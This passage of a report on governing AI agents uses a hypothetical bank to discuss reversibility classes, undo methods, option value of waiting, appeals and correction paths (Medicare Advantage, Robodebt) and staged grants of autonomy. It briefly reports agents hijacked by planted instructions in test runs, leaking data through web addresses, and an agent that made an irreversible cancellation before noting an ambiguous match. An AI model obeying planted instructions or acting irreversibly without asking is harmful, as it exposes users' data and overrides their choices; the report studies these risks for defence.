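The disagreements were also concentrated where they matter most, among the R1 tools. Sufi moved 30 of the 31 sampled R1 tools to a higher class, but kept 30 of the 34 sampled R4 tools in R4. People apparently find it much easier to agree that publishing a secret is irreversible than that an action is safe enough for an agent to take without asking. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might have seen the change and who could restore the earlier state.

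Waghmare and Sufi then applied their rules to records of 2,158 earlier runs in which agents worked on simulated tasks. The agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In 949 of the runs, the task contained planted instructions meant to hijack the agent. The hijacking succeeded in 47 of these, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of the 47.

| Rule for when to ask a person | Harmful actions stopped for approval (of 29) | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
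|---|---|---|
| Ask only before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every action that writes something | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility classes with session tracking | 29 | 1,904 |

The 11 extra cases that brought the result to 29 out of 29 all came from the way the system treated web visits. An agent can leak data by putting it in the address of a page it requests, so once the agent had read data, the system put visits to any site not on an approved list into R4. When the researchers treated web visits as ordinary reading, the system stopped only 18. Finer grades of reversibility contributed nothing to the improvement, which came from tracking possible leaks.

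The classes also didn't reduce approval requests on harmless runs; the number rose by nine. Requests would fall only if many ordinary changes were fully restorable. Saving a copy before each eligible file change removed just one of the 1,904 requests. A bank that adopts these classes to spare its officers some of their 500 daily sign-offs may therefore see no reduction.

Nobody knows whether a person would have refused the 29 harmful actions, because the runs had already taken place. Pausing for approval gives reviewers a chance to prevent harm but doesn't guarantee it, since they approve many bad requests.

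### Restoring a file can erase someone else's work

At 10:00 the lending agent writes the wrong income in a borrower's file. At 11:00 an officer adds a note that the borrower is in hospital and the bank should not call. At noon someone notices the wrong income and restores the copy saved at 9:59. This corrects the income but also erases the officer's note.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. The simplest restores the whole saved copy. The second restores it only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. The third compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, and is meant to remove only what the agent changed. They tested each method four times in each situation.

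| What a colleague did after the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if unchanged | Remove only the agent's edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Worked | Worked | Worked |
| Edited another paragraph | Erased the colleague's work | Left the file alone | Worked |
| Edited the same line | Erased the colleague's work | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |

Leaving the file alone protects the colleague's work but doesn't correct the mistake, so a person still has to do that. If the officer had corrected the borrower's income to a third figure, no program could determine from the text alone which figure was right.

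The researchers found the same problem in a database. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and removing the table also deleted the row. The database was then as it had been before the agent acted, so a test that compared only those two states would have passed. A proper test also has to check that other people's later work is still there.

Small differences between systems can also affect whether an action can be undone. When the researchers closed a browser tab with an unsaved draft in an ordinary text box, they could recover the draft by reopening the tab in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Drafts in a more elaborate text editor were lost in all three browsers. A general label such as "closing a tab is reversible" would therefore be wrong for some users.

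An interface can show users these problems before they press "undo". *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents one for agents that operate ordinary programs through the screen. The user marks what must change and what must stay the same, and a preview shows which completed steps the system cannot undo. The system restored the protected earlier state in four of six trials. Two comparison systems, which had no restore function, failed in all eight of theirs, so the comparison mostly shows that having a restore function helps.

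In a separate study with 37 people, users of this interface trusted the agent more and felt better able to recover from mistakes, although the researchers had kept the agent's results the same. But an undo button that works four times out of six may give people more confidence than it deserves.

### The value of waiting

When nobody can undo an action, it may be worth delaying even if that means giving up some benefit. Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed this argument for decisions about land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. A developer can wait a year to clear a forest, but cannot get the same forest back after clearing it. If people will learn more about the forest's value during that year, waiting has an extra value that a simple comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out.

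Suppose the bank has an agent that watches for fraud, and it suspects that a criminal controls an account. Closing the account gains 60 if the suspicion is correct, which has a probability of 0.7. It loses 100 if the account belongs to an honest customer. The units could be hundreds of euros, and they include the customer's losses as well as the bank's. Closing the account now is worth, on average,

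$$0.7 \times 60 - 0.3 \times 100 = 12$$

That is better than doing nothing, so an agent that compared only these two options would close it. But the bank could also freeze the account for a day. This costs 5 and reveals the truth, after which the bank closes the account if it belongs to a criminal and reopens it if it doesn't:

$$0.7 \times 60 + 0.3 \times 0 - 5 = 37$$

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the value of keeping the choice open as the difference between choosing after the facts are known and choosing before:

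$$E[\max(\text{close},\ \text{keep})] - \max(E[\text{close}],\ E[\text{keep}]) = 42 - 12 = 30$$

Here *E* means the average over both possibilities. The freeze costs 5 of this 30, leaving a gain of 25. The bank should therefore freeze the account first, even if it cares only about the average outcome and not about risk.

Now suppose the bank can fully undo a mistaken closure at a cost of *c*. Closing the account at once is then better if

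$$0.7 \times 60 - 0.3c > 37$$

which means that *c* has to be less than about 17. If undoing the closure costs 10, for example, acting at once is worth 39 and freezing first is worth 37. In general, waiting pays when it costs less than the probability of a mistake multiplied by the cost of putting the mistake right.

"Fully" is important here. If undoing the closure costs 10, but the customer has meanwhile missed a rent payment and lost 40 that nobody reimburses, the mistake costs 50 in total. Acting at once is then worth only 27, and the bank should freeze the account.

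OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains that delay gains nothing when no further information can resolve the uncertainty. If the freeze reveals nothing, the bank faces the same gamble a day later and has paid 5 for the delay, so its expected gain falls from 12 to 7. With these numbers, the freeze is worthwhile if it has more than a one-in-six chance of revealing the truth.

Waiting can also do damage. In the OECD's example, delaying climate policy avoids spending money that can't be recovered but allows more warming, which may also be irreversible. The stakes are lower with a frozen account, but an honest customer may need that money today. If the bank counts only its own administrative cost as the 5, it will freeze accounts too readily.

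Arrow and Fisher's argument is also limited because it assumes that information arrives regardless of what the decision-maker does, as Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value*. But a bank sees repayment only on the loans it makes, so it may learn nothing by leaving an application in a queue for a month. It could learn more by making a small first loan than by waiting a long time.

Sometimes an agent could get the missing information in a few seconds by asking the user. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports a test in which more than one record matched the user's request to cancel something, so the agent could have asked which one to cancel. Under one of the test conditions, an agent using Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other match in its final message in 63% of the runs where it went ahead, but by then it had already made the irreversible cancellation.

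### A leaked document and a late loan

If the lending agent emails a spreadsheet of customers' incomes to the wrong broker, the bank cannot undo the leak, even though it still has its own copy and can ask the broker to delete the other one. The broker may already have read the spreadsheet or passed it on, and deleting it would not make anyone forget what they had read.

If the leaked spreadsheet contained passwords, the bank could change them all, and the leaked ones would soon be useless. It has no similar remedy for a customer's medical history or record of past debts. The bank should therefore ask whether it can make the leaked information useless, as well as whether it can get the document back.

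A loan that the bank refuses and later grants is a harder case. Say the bank discovers three wrong refusals after three weeks and approves all three loans on the original terms. The first applicant had not needed the money yet and has lost little. The second borrowed elsewhere and paid €300 more in interest and fees, which the bank can reimburse. The third lost a flat near an elderly parent, and the landlord has let it to someone else. The bank's system records three identical reversals, but the effect on the first applicant was reversible, the effect on the second can be compensated, and the effect on the third is irreversible.

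Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time only moves forward. By that standard, even the first applicant's loss of three weeks is irreversible. A meaning that covers every loss can't help anyone decide, so Sunstein looks for narrower ones. One is the loss of future options, which the value of waiting measures. The other is the loss of something qualitatively distinctive, such as a species. The loss of the flat fits this second meaning better, because money can pay for another flat, but it may not be near the parent.

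This gives the bank a practical reason to ask applicants about deadlines. It could first review refusals for people who are about to lose a home, since an error found within two days may do them no harm. A right to demand reversal cannot help them in the same way after they have lost the flat.

### Small changes that add up

A bank can be able to reverse every one of an agent's changes and still be unable to reverse all of them. Imagine that an agent wrongly moves the repayment dates of 10,000 borrowers over a month. The old dates remain in a backup for another 20 working days. An officer needs 15 minutes to restore each one, because the borrower may have made plans around the new date. Five officers working eight hours a day can restore

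$$5 \times 32 \times 20 = 3{,}200$$

dates before the backup expires. The other 6,800 changes become permanent, although each would have been easy to reverse on its own.

The remedy is to limit how many changes can be waiting for review at once. With five officers and 20 days, the agent would have to stop after 3,200 unreviewed changes.

Many small choices can also remove an alternative that nobody meant to give up. The economist Alfred Kahn called this the "tyranny of small decisions" in 1966. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), Kahn supposes that 100 consumers each choose an option and that their choices together produce one large market decision. The same consumers might have voted against that decision if asked.

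Borrowers at the bank might each choose the lending agent over a loan officer because it answers within minutes, and any of them could choose an officer next time. But if nearly everyone picks the agent for two years, the bank may let most of its officers go. Borrowers who wanted a quick answer on one loan will then have lost the chance to discuss a complicated case with a person, and the bank will find it harder to take authority back from the agent.

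Labels on individual actions cannot reveal either problem. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of actions are irreversible has this weakness because it is based on separate tool calls and cannot show how they combine. The bank would have to track totals, such as how many changes it has yet to review and how many officers could still handle an application without the agent.

### Should reversibility be the main test of autonomy?

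In some designs, what an agent may do alone depends largely on whether the action can be undone. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* calls the split between reversible and irreversible capabilities its "load-bearing distinction". *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) requires every autonomous act by software to be authorised, continuously audited and reversible. The book proposes a model and reports no measurements of how it performs.

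A good argument for this approach is that nobody can foresee every way an agent will go wrong, but a saved copy works whatever caused the mistake. A programmer whose agent ruins a draft can go back to yesterday's version without knowing what happened. For work that stays inside a private folder, reversibility may be nearly all that matters.

The argument fails when an action affects people before anyone reverses it. If the fraud agent freezes 1,000 accounts a month and 2% of the freezes are wrong, 20 honest customers lose access to their money. Suppose it freezes their accounts at 18:00 on Friday and an officer unfreezes them at 9:00 on Monday. Each customer has gone 63 hours without being able to buy food or medicine from that account, even though the bank needed only one click to reverse each freeze.

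An email asking an applicant for a missing payslip cannot be unsent, but it is almost always harmless. A rule that allowed only reversible actions would let the agent freeze accounts by itself but require a person to approve thousands of these emails.

A better estimate includes how long the harm lasts:

$$\text{expected harm} = p\,(ht + c + r)$$

Here *p* is the probability that the action is wrong, *h* is the harm per hour while it stands, *t* is the hours until someone reverses it, *c* is the cost of reversing it and *r* is the harm that remains afterwards. A freeze with *p* = 2%, *h* = €10, *t* = 63, *c* = €5 and *r* = 0 has an expected harm of €12.70. An email with a 2% chance of being unnecessary, which would then waste €1 of someone's time, has an expected harm of €0.02. The freeze is reversible, but its expected harm is more than 600 times that of the email, which can't be unsent.

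If an officer works at weekends and corrects wrong freezes within two hours, the expected harm of a freeze falls to €0.50. The harm falls because someone notices the mistake sooner, even though the freeze is just as reversible as before. Being able to undo an action is therefore a weak reason to let an agent act on its own if nobody is watching for errors.

Waghmare and Sufi similarly write that the existence of an undo command is "an insufficient justification for autonomy", and they do not offer their classes as a replacement for judging severity or authorisation. Their scheme also puts changes to access and availability in R3, so an agent would have to ask before freezing any account. That rule is sensible, but it is based on the harm of losing access rather than the difficulty of undoing the freeze, since unfreezing an account may take one click.

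Reversibility is useful for deciding the order of an agent's work. Zhai and colleagues recommend restructuring tasks so that irreversible steps come later, when the user has had more time to notice a problem or change the instructions. The lending agent could record a refusal in the file immediately but hold the letter for 24 hours. During that day, software could recheck the income figures and an officer could review the cases of applicants with urgent deadlines. Without such checks, the hold would only delay refusals to 4,000 people a month.

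## Correction paths: how a wrong decision is challenged and put right

Holding refusal letters for a day helps only if someone at the bank notices the mistake in time. Once a wrong refusal has gone out, the applicant is most likely to notice it. The applicant then needs a correction path, a way for people to notice, challenge, review and remedy an error.

### Five responses to a mistake

Suppose the lending agent refuses a teacher's application because it still counts a car loan she repaid last year. The bank can respond in five ways, and none of them can replace another.

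Stopping the agent prevents further refusals, but the teacher still has no loan. An officer who spots the error can override the decision, replacing it on the bank's own initiative. An appeal starts with the teacher, who asks someone to review the decision. Compensation makes up for what she lost while the refusal stood, such as the extra interest on a loan from another lender. The bank can also change the system so that the agent checks that a debt still exists before counting it, which protects future applicants but does not help her.

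If a bank approves the teacher's loan on appeal and does nothing else, its agent will go on refusing people who have repaid their car loans.

### The steps of a correction path

| Step | What the bank provides | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A letter that explains the refusal, the agent's part in it and how to object | The teacher doesn't know there is anything to challenge |
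| Identifiable decision | A reference number that links the letter to one decision | Staff cannot tell which of several automated steps she is disputing |
| Record | The data, model version and criteria in use that day | The reviewer can only rerun the agent, which may have changed since |
| Standing to complain | A right to object for applicants and for anyone whose data the agent used | The bank turns away a partner whose debts the agent counted wrongly |
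| Reviewer with power | An officer who can approve the loan | The teacher gets a sympathetic letter and the same result |
| Deadline | An answer within five working days, or two in urgent cases | She wins after the landlord has let the flat to someone else |
| Remedy | The loan, a corrected file and any costs she can show | The bank admits the mistake and she still has no loan |
| Search for similar cases | A check of other refusals for the same fault | Only people who complain get a correction |

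People who design and study agents have published much less about how to challenge and correct an agent's decisions than about what agents can do. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public documents on agents, 46 of them research papers. Forty documents clearly described the agent's use of tools, and 37 clearly described some record of its actions. Only two clearly described a way to undo or repair an action's effects, and only one clearly described a way to challenge an action. That one was a general proposal for contestable AI, not an account of a working agent. No second coder independently checked these judgements, and the systems may have controls that the documents leave out.

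Shi and DiFranzo also point out that the person who needs a remedy may not be the person who gave the agent its task. If a booking agent cancels another passenger's travel, its operator may have a complete log while the passenger has no notice or reference number. Instead of the whole log, the passenger needs only to know what the agent did to the booking, who authorised it, which organisation is responsible and where to ask for a correction.

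### Why 184 wrong refusals stand

Suppose applicants appeal 10% of the bank's 200 wrong refusals and win 80% of those appeals. The number of corrections each month is

$$200 \times 0.10 \times 0.80 = 16$$

The other 184 refusals stand, 180 of them because nobody appealed and four because the reviewer made a mistake. Better reviewers could therefore help at most four more people a month, while doubling appeals would help 16 more.

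The bank's complaint figures may hide this. Suppose applicants also appeal 190 of the 3,800 correct refusals (5%) and lose every time. The bank then receives 210 appeals and overturns 16 of them, or about 8%. A manager could easily take this low rate as a sign that the agent is nearly always right, even though 92% of its wrong refusals are still in place.

A search for similar cases can reach people who never appeal. Say 100 of the 200 wrong refusals have the same cause as the teacher's. Ten of these applicants appeal and eight win, which leaves 92 without a loan. The bank then searches the month's refusals for files in which the agent counted a debt that the credit record lists as repaid. It finds 300 more files, including 80 of the 92. Rechecking all 300 at 15 minutes each takes 75 hours.

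| Arrangement | Wrong refusals corrected | Wrong refusals left |
|---|---|---|
| 10% appeal and 80% of them win | 16 | 184 |
| The same, with reviewers who never err | 20 | 180 |
| Twice as many appeals | 32 | 168 |
| The original appeals plus the search | 96 | 104 |

An officer or a separate program has to do the rechecking, because the same agent would probably count the same repaid loans again.

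The search also depends on at least one successful appeal to reveal the fault. Each wrongly refused applicant has an 8% chance of appealing and winning, so if *n* people suffer from a fault and act independently, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is

$$1 - 0.92^n$$

A fault that affects 30 people a month has a 92% chance of being discovered that month. For a fault that affects five people, perhaps because the agent misreads an unusual kind of pension, the chance is 34%. To find rare faults, the bank can recheck a random sample of refusals that nobody has appealed.

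### Appeals against US health insurers

Medicare Advantage is a large real-world example of how people use appeals. In this programme, private insurers cover people who qualify for Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people, and require approval in advance (prior authorisation) for some treatments. The published figures combine denials by people, simple rules and AI systems, so they are evidence about appeals, not about the accuracy of AI.

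Medicare Advantage insurers made 52.8 million prior authorization decisions in 2024 and denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials. That comes to roughly 380,000 reversals, while about 3.6 million denials were not appealed.

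Nobody can work out from the appeals alone how many of the 3.6 million unchallenged denials were mistakes, and it would be wrong to assume 80%. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. KFF, a health policy research organisation, also notes that some successful appeals may only have supplied a document missing from the original request.

In the newest figures, for 2025, six large insurers reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The 2025 figure covers only the largest insurers and leaves out urgent requests, so it does not establish that reversals became less common. Insurers also did not have to publish how many appeals they received, so one that reported reversing 0% might have won every appeal or received none.

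The reversal rate was lower in two other insurance markets, at 47% in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace. In Medicare Advantage, unlike in the other two markets, a case goes automatically to an independent reviewer if the insurer upholds its own denial. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this automatic review makes Medicare Advantage insurers take the first appeal more seriously. This is plausible, but the three markets also cover different patients and treatments.

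Reversal rates differ even more between kinds of care. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers 19 insurers in June 2024. Patients appealed 18% of denials for skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term care after a hospital stay, and insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials. For long-term care hospitals, insurers reversed only 36% of appealed denials, the same office reports in *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*.

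AHIP, the insurers' trade association, objected that the two reports ignore wide variations in the cost and quality of such care (Becker's Payer Issues' *Health plans challenge OIG’s MA post-acute findings*). Those variations may justify checking requests carefully, but they don't explain why insurers reversed 95% of their skilled nursing denials as soon as someone challenged them.

### Robodebt

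People won appeals against Australia's Robodebt scheme, but the government kept using the method those appeals had rejected. Robodebt, which was simple automation rather than an AI agent, ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the program took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with the income they had reported while receiving benefits.

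Suppose someone earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second, when she claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. A year has 26 fortnights, so averaging gives

$$\frac{13{,}000}{26} = 500$$

The program would find A$500 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when she had none.

The department then required her to explain the discrepancy. If she didn't, it decided that she owed the money. The recipient had to disprove the debt, although normally whoever claims a debt has to prove it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that this often meant finding payslips and bank statements from several years earlier, although the department had the power to demand those documents itself. Someone who had lost the payslips, or who never saw the letter, could end up with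 a debt for that reason alone.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Federal Court also refers to many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to these debts.

The appeals tribunal rejected income averaging many times. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the department neither appealed against Terry Carney's 2017 tribunal rulings nor followed their reasoning. An appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases public. By accepting each defeat, the department avoided publicity and could keep using the method on everyone else.

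Some of the rulings apparently went unread. The manager of the department's appeals branch told the royal commission, a public inquiry into the scheme, that the branch's 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023)). That is about 33 decisions per person per year. Even if the staff had no time to read them all, one person could have sorted the rulings by subject and picked out those on averaging.

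Putting things right has taken much longer than the scheme lasted. Recipients began a class action in November 2019 and settled it in 2021 for about A$112 million. The royal commission later published thousands of documents, which supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation and up to A$60 million for administering the payments.

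People who paid the government more than they owed can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 without proving any loss. Those who paid nothing, or no more than they owed, can get A$1,000 if they show that the false debt harmed them. Anyone with a larger loss can ask for an individual assessment. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the fixed payments should go out between October 2026 and March 2027, and the individual ones should start in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began. The payments are in addition to earlier refunds and debt cancellations, but only people who registered by May 2026 can receive them.

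The Australian Government has accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle. Several are meant to stop officials from ignoring tribunal rulings.

### How a complaint reaches someone who can change practice

Robodebt lacked what Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, calls "authoritative corrigibility", an institution's ability to connect a well-founded challenge to a decision that can change what the institution does. It has four parts: a way to record the evidence, access to someone responsible, a reasoned answer that others can review, and the practical power to carry that answer out.

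A challenge can fail at several points. It may go unrecorded, or the record may never reach decision-makers. It may reach people who see the problem but have no authority to act, as can happen with a company's AI ethics staff. Or someone with authority may know of the problem and choose to do nothing. Challenges to Robodebt failed in at least two of these ways. The head of appeals had not read an important ruling, and the department carried on despite legal advice that income averaging was unlawful.

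Tran also asks whether the institution still has a workable alternative, and compares two imaginary hospitals. At one, a committee can suspend an AI system, but the hospital has no safe way to work without it. At the other, changing systems would be easy, but nobody has to consider complaints. Neither hospital can correct a mistake, and giving the first one a better complaints procedure would not help. A bank that had laid off most of its loan officers would have the same problem as the first hospital.

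The review is conceptual. It draws on 72 works, mostly about how countries control their AI systems, and does not study individual appeals. Still, its four parts suggest a rule for the bank. Whenever an applicant wins an appeal, the reviewer reports the cause to the head of consumer lending. The head then has ten working days either to fix it and order a search for similar cases, or to explain in writing why neither is necessary. Deciding to change nothing can be legitimate if the reasons are on file and someone can reopen the question.

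### Rights to review and explanation in the EU

Under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, a company that relies on a contract or consent to make a solely automated decision must at least let the person affected have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 12 gives the company a month to respond, and up to two more if the case is complex, which may be too long for someone about to lose a flat. Article 22(3) does not specify what the human reviewer must know or how carefully they must review the decision.

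To contest a decision, a person needs some idea of how the company reached it. The Court of Justice ruled on this in Case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor credit risk. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a mathematical formula would not. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

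For the teacher, such an explanation could be "Without the car loan, we would have approved your application", which shows her which fact to dispute. The bank can test this by removing the loan from a copy of her file and running the agent again, several times if its answers vary.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to have the deployer explain an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the output of most kinds of high-risk system, including credit assessment, if they significantly affect someone in a way that the person believes harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22(3) of the GDPR, it also applies when a person makes the final decision. But it gives no right to a new decision, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The Act's main rules for high-risk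 systems are not yet in force.

The teacher can therefore demand that a person reconsider if the agent refuses her on its own. But if an officer carefully reviews the agent's proposal and then refuses her, she may have only a future right to an explanation and any appeal the bank chooses to offer.

### The US rule on errors with electronic agents

Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, sets a contract law rule for some mistakes that people make when they deal with software. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing each step. That includes ordinary online order forms as well as AI agents.

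Suppose an American borrower means to request $5,000 but types $50,000, and the lender's software issues the loan immediately. She can cancel its effect if four conditions hold:

1. The software gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error.
2. She tells the lender promptly after discovering it, and says that she did not intend to be bound.
3. She takes reasonable steps to return the money, following the lender's reasonable instructions.
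4. She has not used the money or benefited from it.

The lender cannot remove this right in its contract, but it can avoid most such cases by showing a confirmation screen. The rule therefore gives companies a reason to let people catch mistakes early.

The rule does not help the teacher, because the bank made the mistake and the result was a refusal. The section refers to an error "made by the individual", so courts will have to decide whether it covers someone whose personal AI agent typed the extra zero. If it doesn't, the ordinary law of mistake applies, which is usually harder to use.

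### Delay, gaming and unequal use

Even a successful appeal takes time. By the time a US health insurer reverses a denial, the patient may already have waited longer for treatment, and KFF warns that such delays may harm patients' health. An organisation that demands money can reduce the harm by waiting to collect it until the appeal is over. A bank that refuses a loan has nothing to suspend, so it can only reduce the harm by answering the appeal faster.

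Suspending a debt also gives people a reason to appeal just to postpone paying. AI may make this more common, since a personal agent can write an appeal in seconds. If all 4,000 refused applicants appealed and each case took 50 minutes, the bank would need 3,333 hours a month, or about 21 full-time officers. If those officers corrected 80% of the wrong refusals and mistakenly overturned 3% of the correct ones, 160 more qualified people would get loans, but so would 114 unqualified ones. Wrong decisions would fall from 200 to 154, and the officers would spend about 21 hours for each wrong refusal they corrected.

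A fee would discourage pointless appeals, but it would also discourage people short of money, who may need the loan most. The bank could instead begin with a quick check of the fact in dispute. Looking up whether the teacher's car loan still exists takes a minute, and the bank can do it more easily than she can. An officer would then spend 50 minutes on an appeal only when a lookup cannot settle it, such as one from an applicant who missed payments while in hospital.

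Organisations can also exploit the appeals process. If only one person in ten objects, it may be cheaper to refuse doubtful cases and reverse the refusal for those who complain than to judge every case carefully. This strategy would produce a high reversal rate, but missing paperwork could too. To distinguish the two causes, a regulator would need to know why each appeal succeeded, and US insurers do not have to report that.

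Appeals also favour people who have the time, confidence or help to make them. KFF reports that in 2024 patients appealed 19.9% of denials by CVS Health but only 1.6% of those by Kaiser. The use of appeals can vary this much within one programme, but the gap does not measure inequality between patients, because the two insurers may deny different kinds of requests.

Suppose half of the bank's 200 wrongly refused applicants have help with paperwork and 15% of them appeal, while the other half have no help and 5% appeal. If 80% of appeals succeed, 12 people in the first group get their loans and only four in the second, although the reviewers treat everyone alike. If the search for repaid loans finds another 40 people in each group, the totals rise to 52 and 44. With appeals alone, the first group is three times as likely as the second to get a correction, and adding the search lowers that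 ratio to about 1.2.

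## Granting, widening and withdrawing authority

When appeals keep revealing the same fault, the bank has to decide whether the lending agent should keep its authority. That decision is much easier if the bank knows who granted the authority, on what evidence and until when. The bank should therefore grant authority in a signed and dated decision, separate from buying the software or switching it on.

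OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a White House budget office memorandum also known as M-25-21, requires US federal agencies to complete an impact assessment before using "high-impact" AI. A colleague who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment. The official who accepts the risk receives the reviewer's comments and signs.

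### What to show before the grant

Before anyone at the bank signs, the bank should be able to show six things:

1. A reason to delegate. For example, officers take three days to answer a small application and the agent takes ten minutes.
2. Evidence from the same task under the same conditions. An agent that summarises files well may still approve the wrong loans.
3. A named accountable party, in this case the head of consumer lending.
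4. Limits that software outside the model enforces.
5. A recovery that staff have rehearsed, such as stopping a mistaken payout before it leaves the bank.
6. A correction path that is open from the first day, with officers free to hear appeals.

A reason to delegate work to an agent may not justify delegating the decision too. Bank of Singapore uses agents to read customers' tax filings, company reports and property documents and draft a memo on where each customer's wealth came from. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), reports that the bank wanted more consistent analysis and less manual drafting. A good draft provides both without giving the agents the power to approve it, so staff still validate and approve every memo, and the agents make no credit decisions.

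*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* tested agents in a simulated beer supply chain and found only a weak link between their autonomy and costs. More autonomy helped the companies far from the final customer and harmed those close to it, so a good result at one point in the chain would have been a poor reason to give agents the same freedom at another.

### What a clean trial can support

Say the bank tests the agent on 3,000 applications and finds no serious error, meaning one it would not accept even once, such as sending an applicant's payslips to a stranger. (Wrong refusals are common enough for the bank to measure directly.) If *p* is the true rate of serious errors and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)<sup>3,000</sup>. To find the highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time, the bank solves

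$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

If the bank finds no serious errors in 3,000 trials, it can say with 95% confidence that the serious error rate is no higher than about 0.1%. At 10,000 applications a month, that allows up to about ten serious errors a month. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 trials are too few to show that. To rule out more than one serious error a month with the same confidence, the bank would need about 30,000 trials without one. A single serious error among the 3,000 would raise the upper limit to about 0.16%, or 16 a month.

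The calculation fails if the trials are not independent. A bank that ran 300 files ten times each would have learned about only 300 applicants, and its limit would be closer to 1%. The limit is also higher for a small group within a large trial. If only 300 of the 3,000 applicants were self-employed, the evidence about them supports a limit of 1%. With 1,000 self-employed applicants a month, that allows up to ten serious errors a month in this group.

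The same amount of evidence gives more assurance when the grant is narrower. If the agent may act alone only on the 2,000 small loans a month that it approves for employees, and all 3,000 trials were of that kind, the 0.1% limit allows two serious errors a month.

### From silent trial to acting alone

The bank can widen the agent's authority in four stages. Officers decide all refusals throughout, so even at the last stage the only decision the agent can make by itself is to approve a loan.

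| Stage | What the agent does | Test before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Judges copies of live applications, and nobody sees or uses the results | No serious error in 3,000 cases, and no more wrong refusals than officers make in any large group of applicants |
| Recommending | Shows its proposals to officers, who decide | Officers catch enough planted errors for their decisions to improve |
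| Acting with approval | Issues terms after an officer signs | No serious error in 3,000 proposals before officers correct them; the enforcement point blocks every forbidden test request; staff stop a test payout in time |
| Acting alone within limits | Approves employees' loans up to €1,000, and later up to €5,000 | Monthly rechecks stay within a set range, or the bank narrows the limits |

In the silent trial, agreement with officers is a poor measure of the agent's accuracy because officers are wrong in 7% of their refusals. A specialist has to recheck the cases where the officers and the agent disagree, and a sample of those where they agree. The agent would fail this trial for self-employed applicants, so officers continue to decide those applications.

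A silent trial also cannot show what officers will do with the agent's proposals, so the next test covers that. By the end of the approval stage, the bank may have gone months without a bad loan because officers removed the bad proposals. To judge whether the agent can work without the officers, the bank has to evaluate the agent's proposals as they were before any corrections.

From October 2025, GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, gave coding agents only to its own employees, for low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. During that phase it set up central logging and a way to connect to approved tools. It planned to add developers at other agencies next, and then contractors, according to IMDA. The bank can likewise vary who uses the agent, which tools it has and which loans it handles. Changing only one of these at a time will make it easier to tell which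 change caused a problem.

### Why earlier evidence weakens

Suppose the software company installs a new model version the day after the trial ends. The 3,000 clean results came from the old version. The new one may be better on average but still make a serious error the old one never made. Its verdicts may also shift, as they did in Han's test.

The bank can build on its earlier review by running the new version on the same 3,000 files and comparing the results. If the two versions differ on 150 files, a specialist needs to read only those, which takes 75 hours at half an hour each, instead of 1,500 hours for all 3,000. The comparison has to include messages and tool use as well as verdicts, because a new version could approve the same applicants but send their documents to the wrong address.

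Evidence can also weaken while the model stays the same. The agent is wrong in 3% of refusals of employees and 23% of refusals of self-employed people, who make up a tenth of the total. If it handled everyone and the self-employed share rose to three-tenths, its error rate would change as follows:

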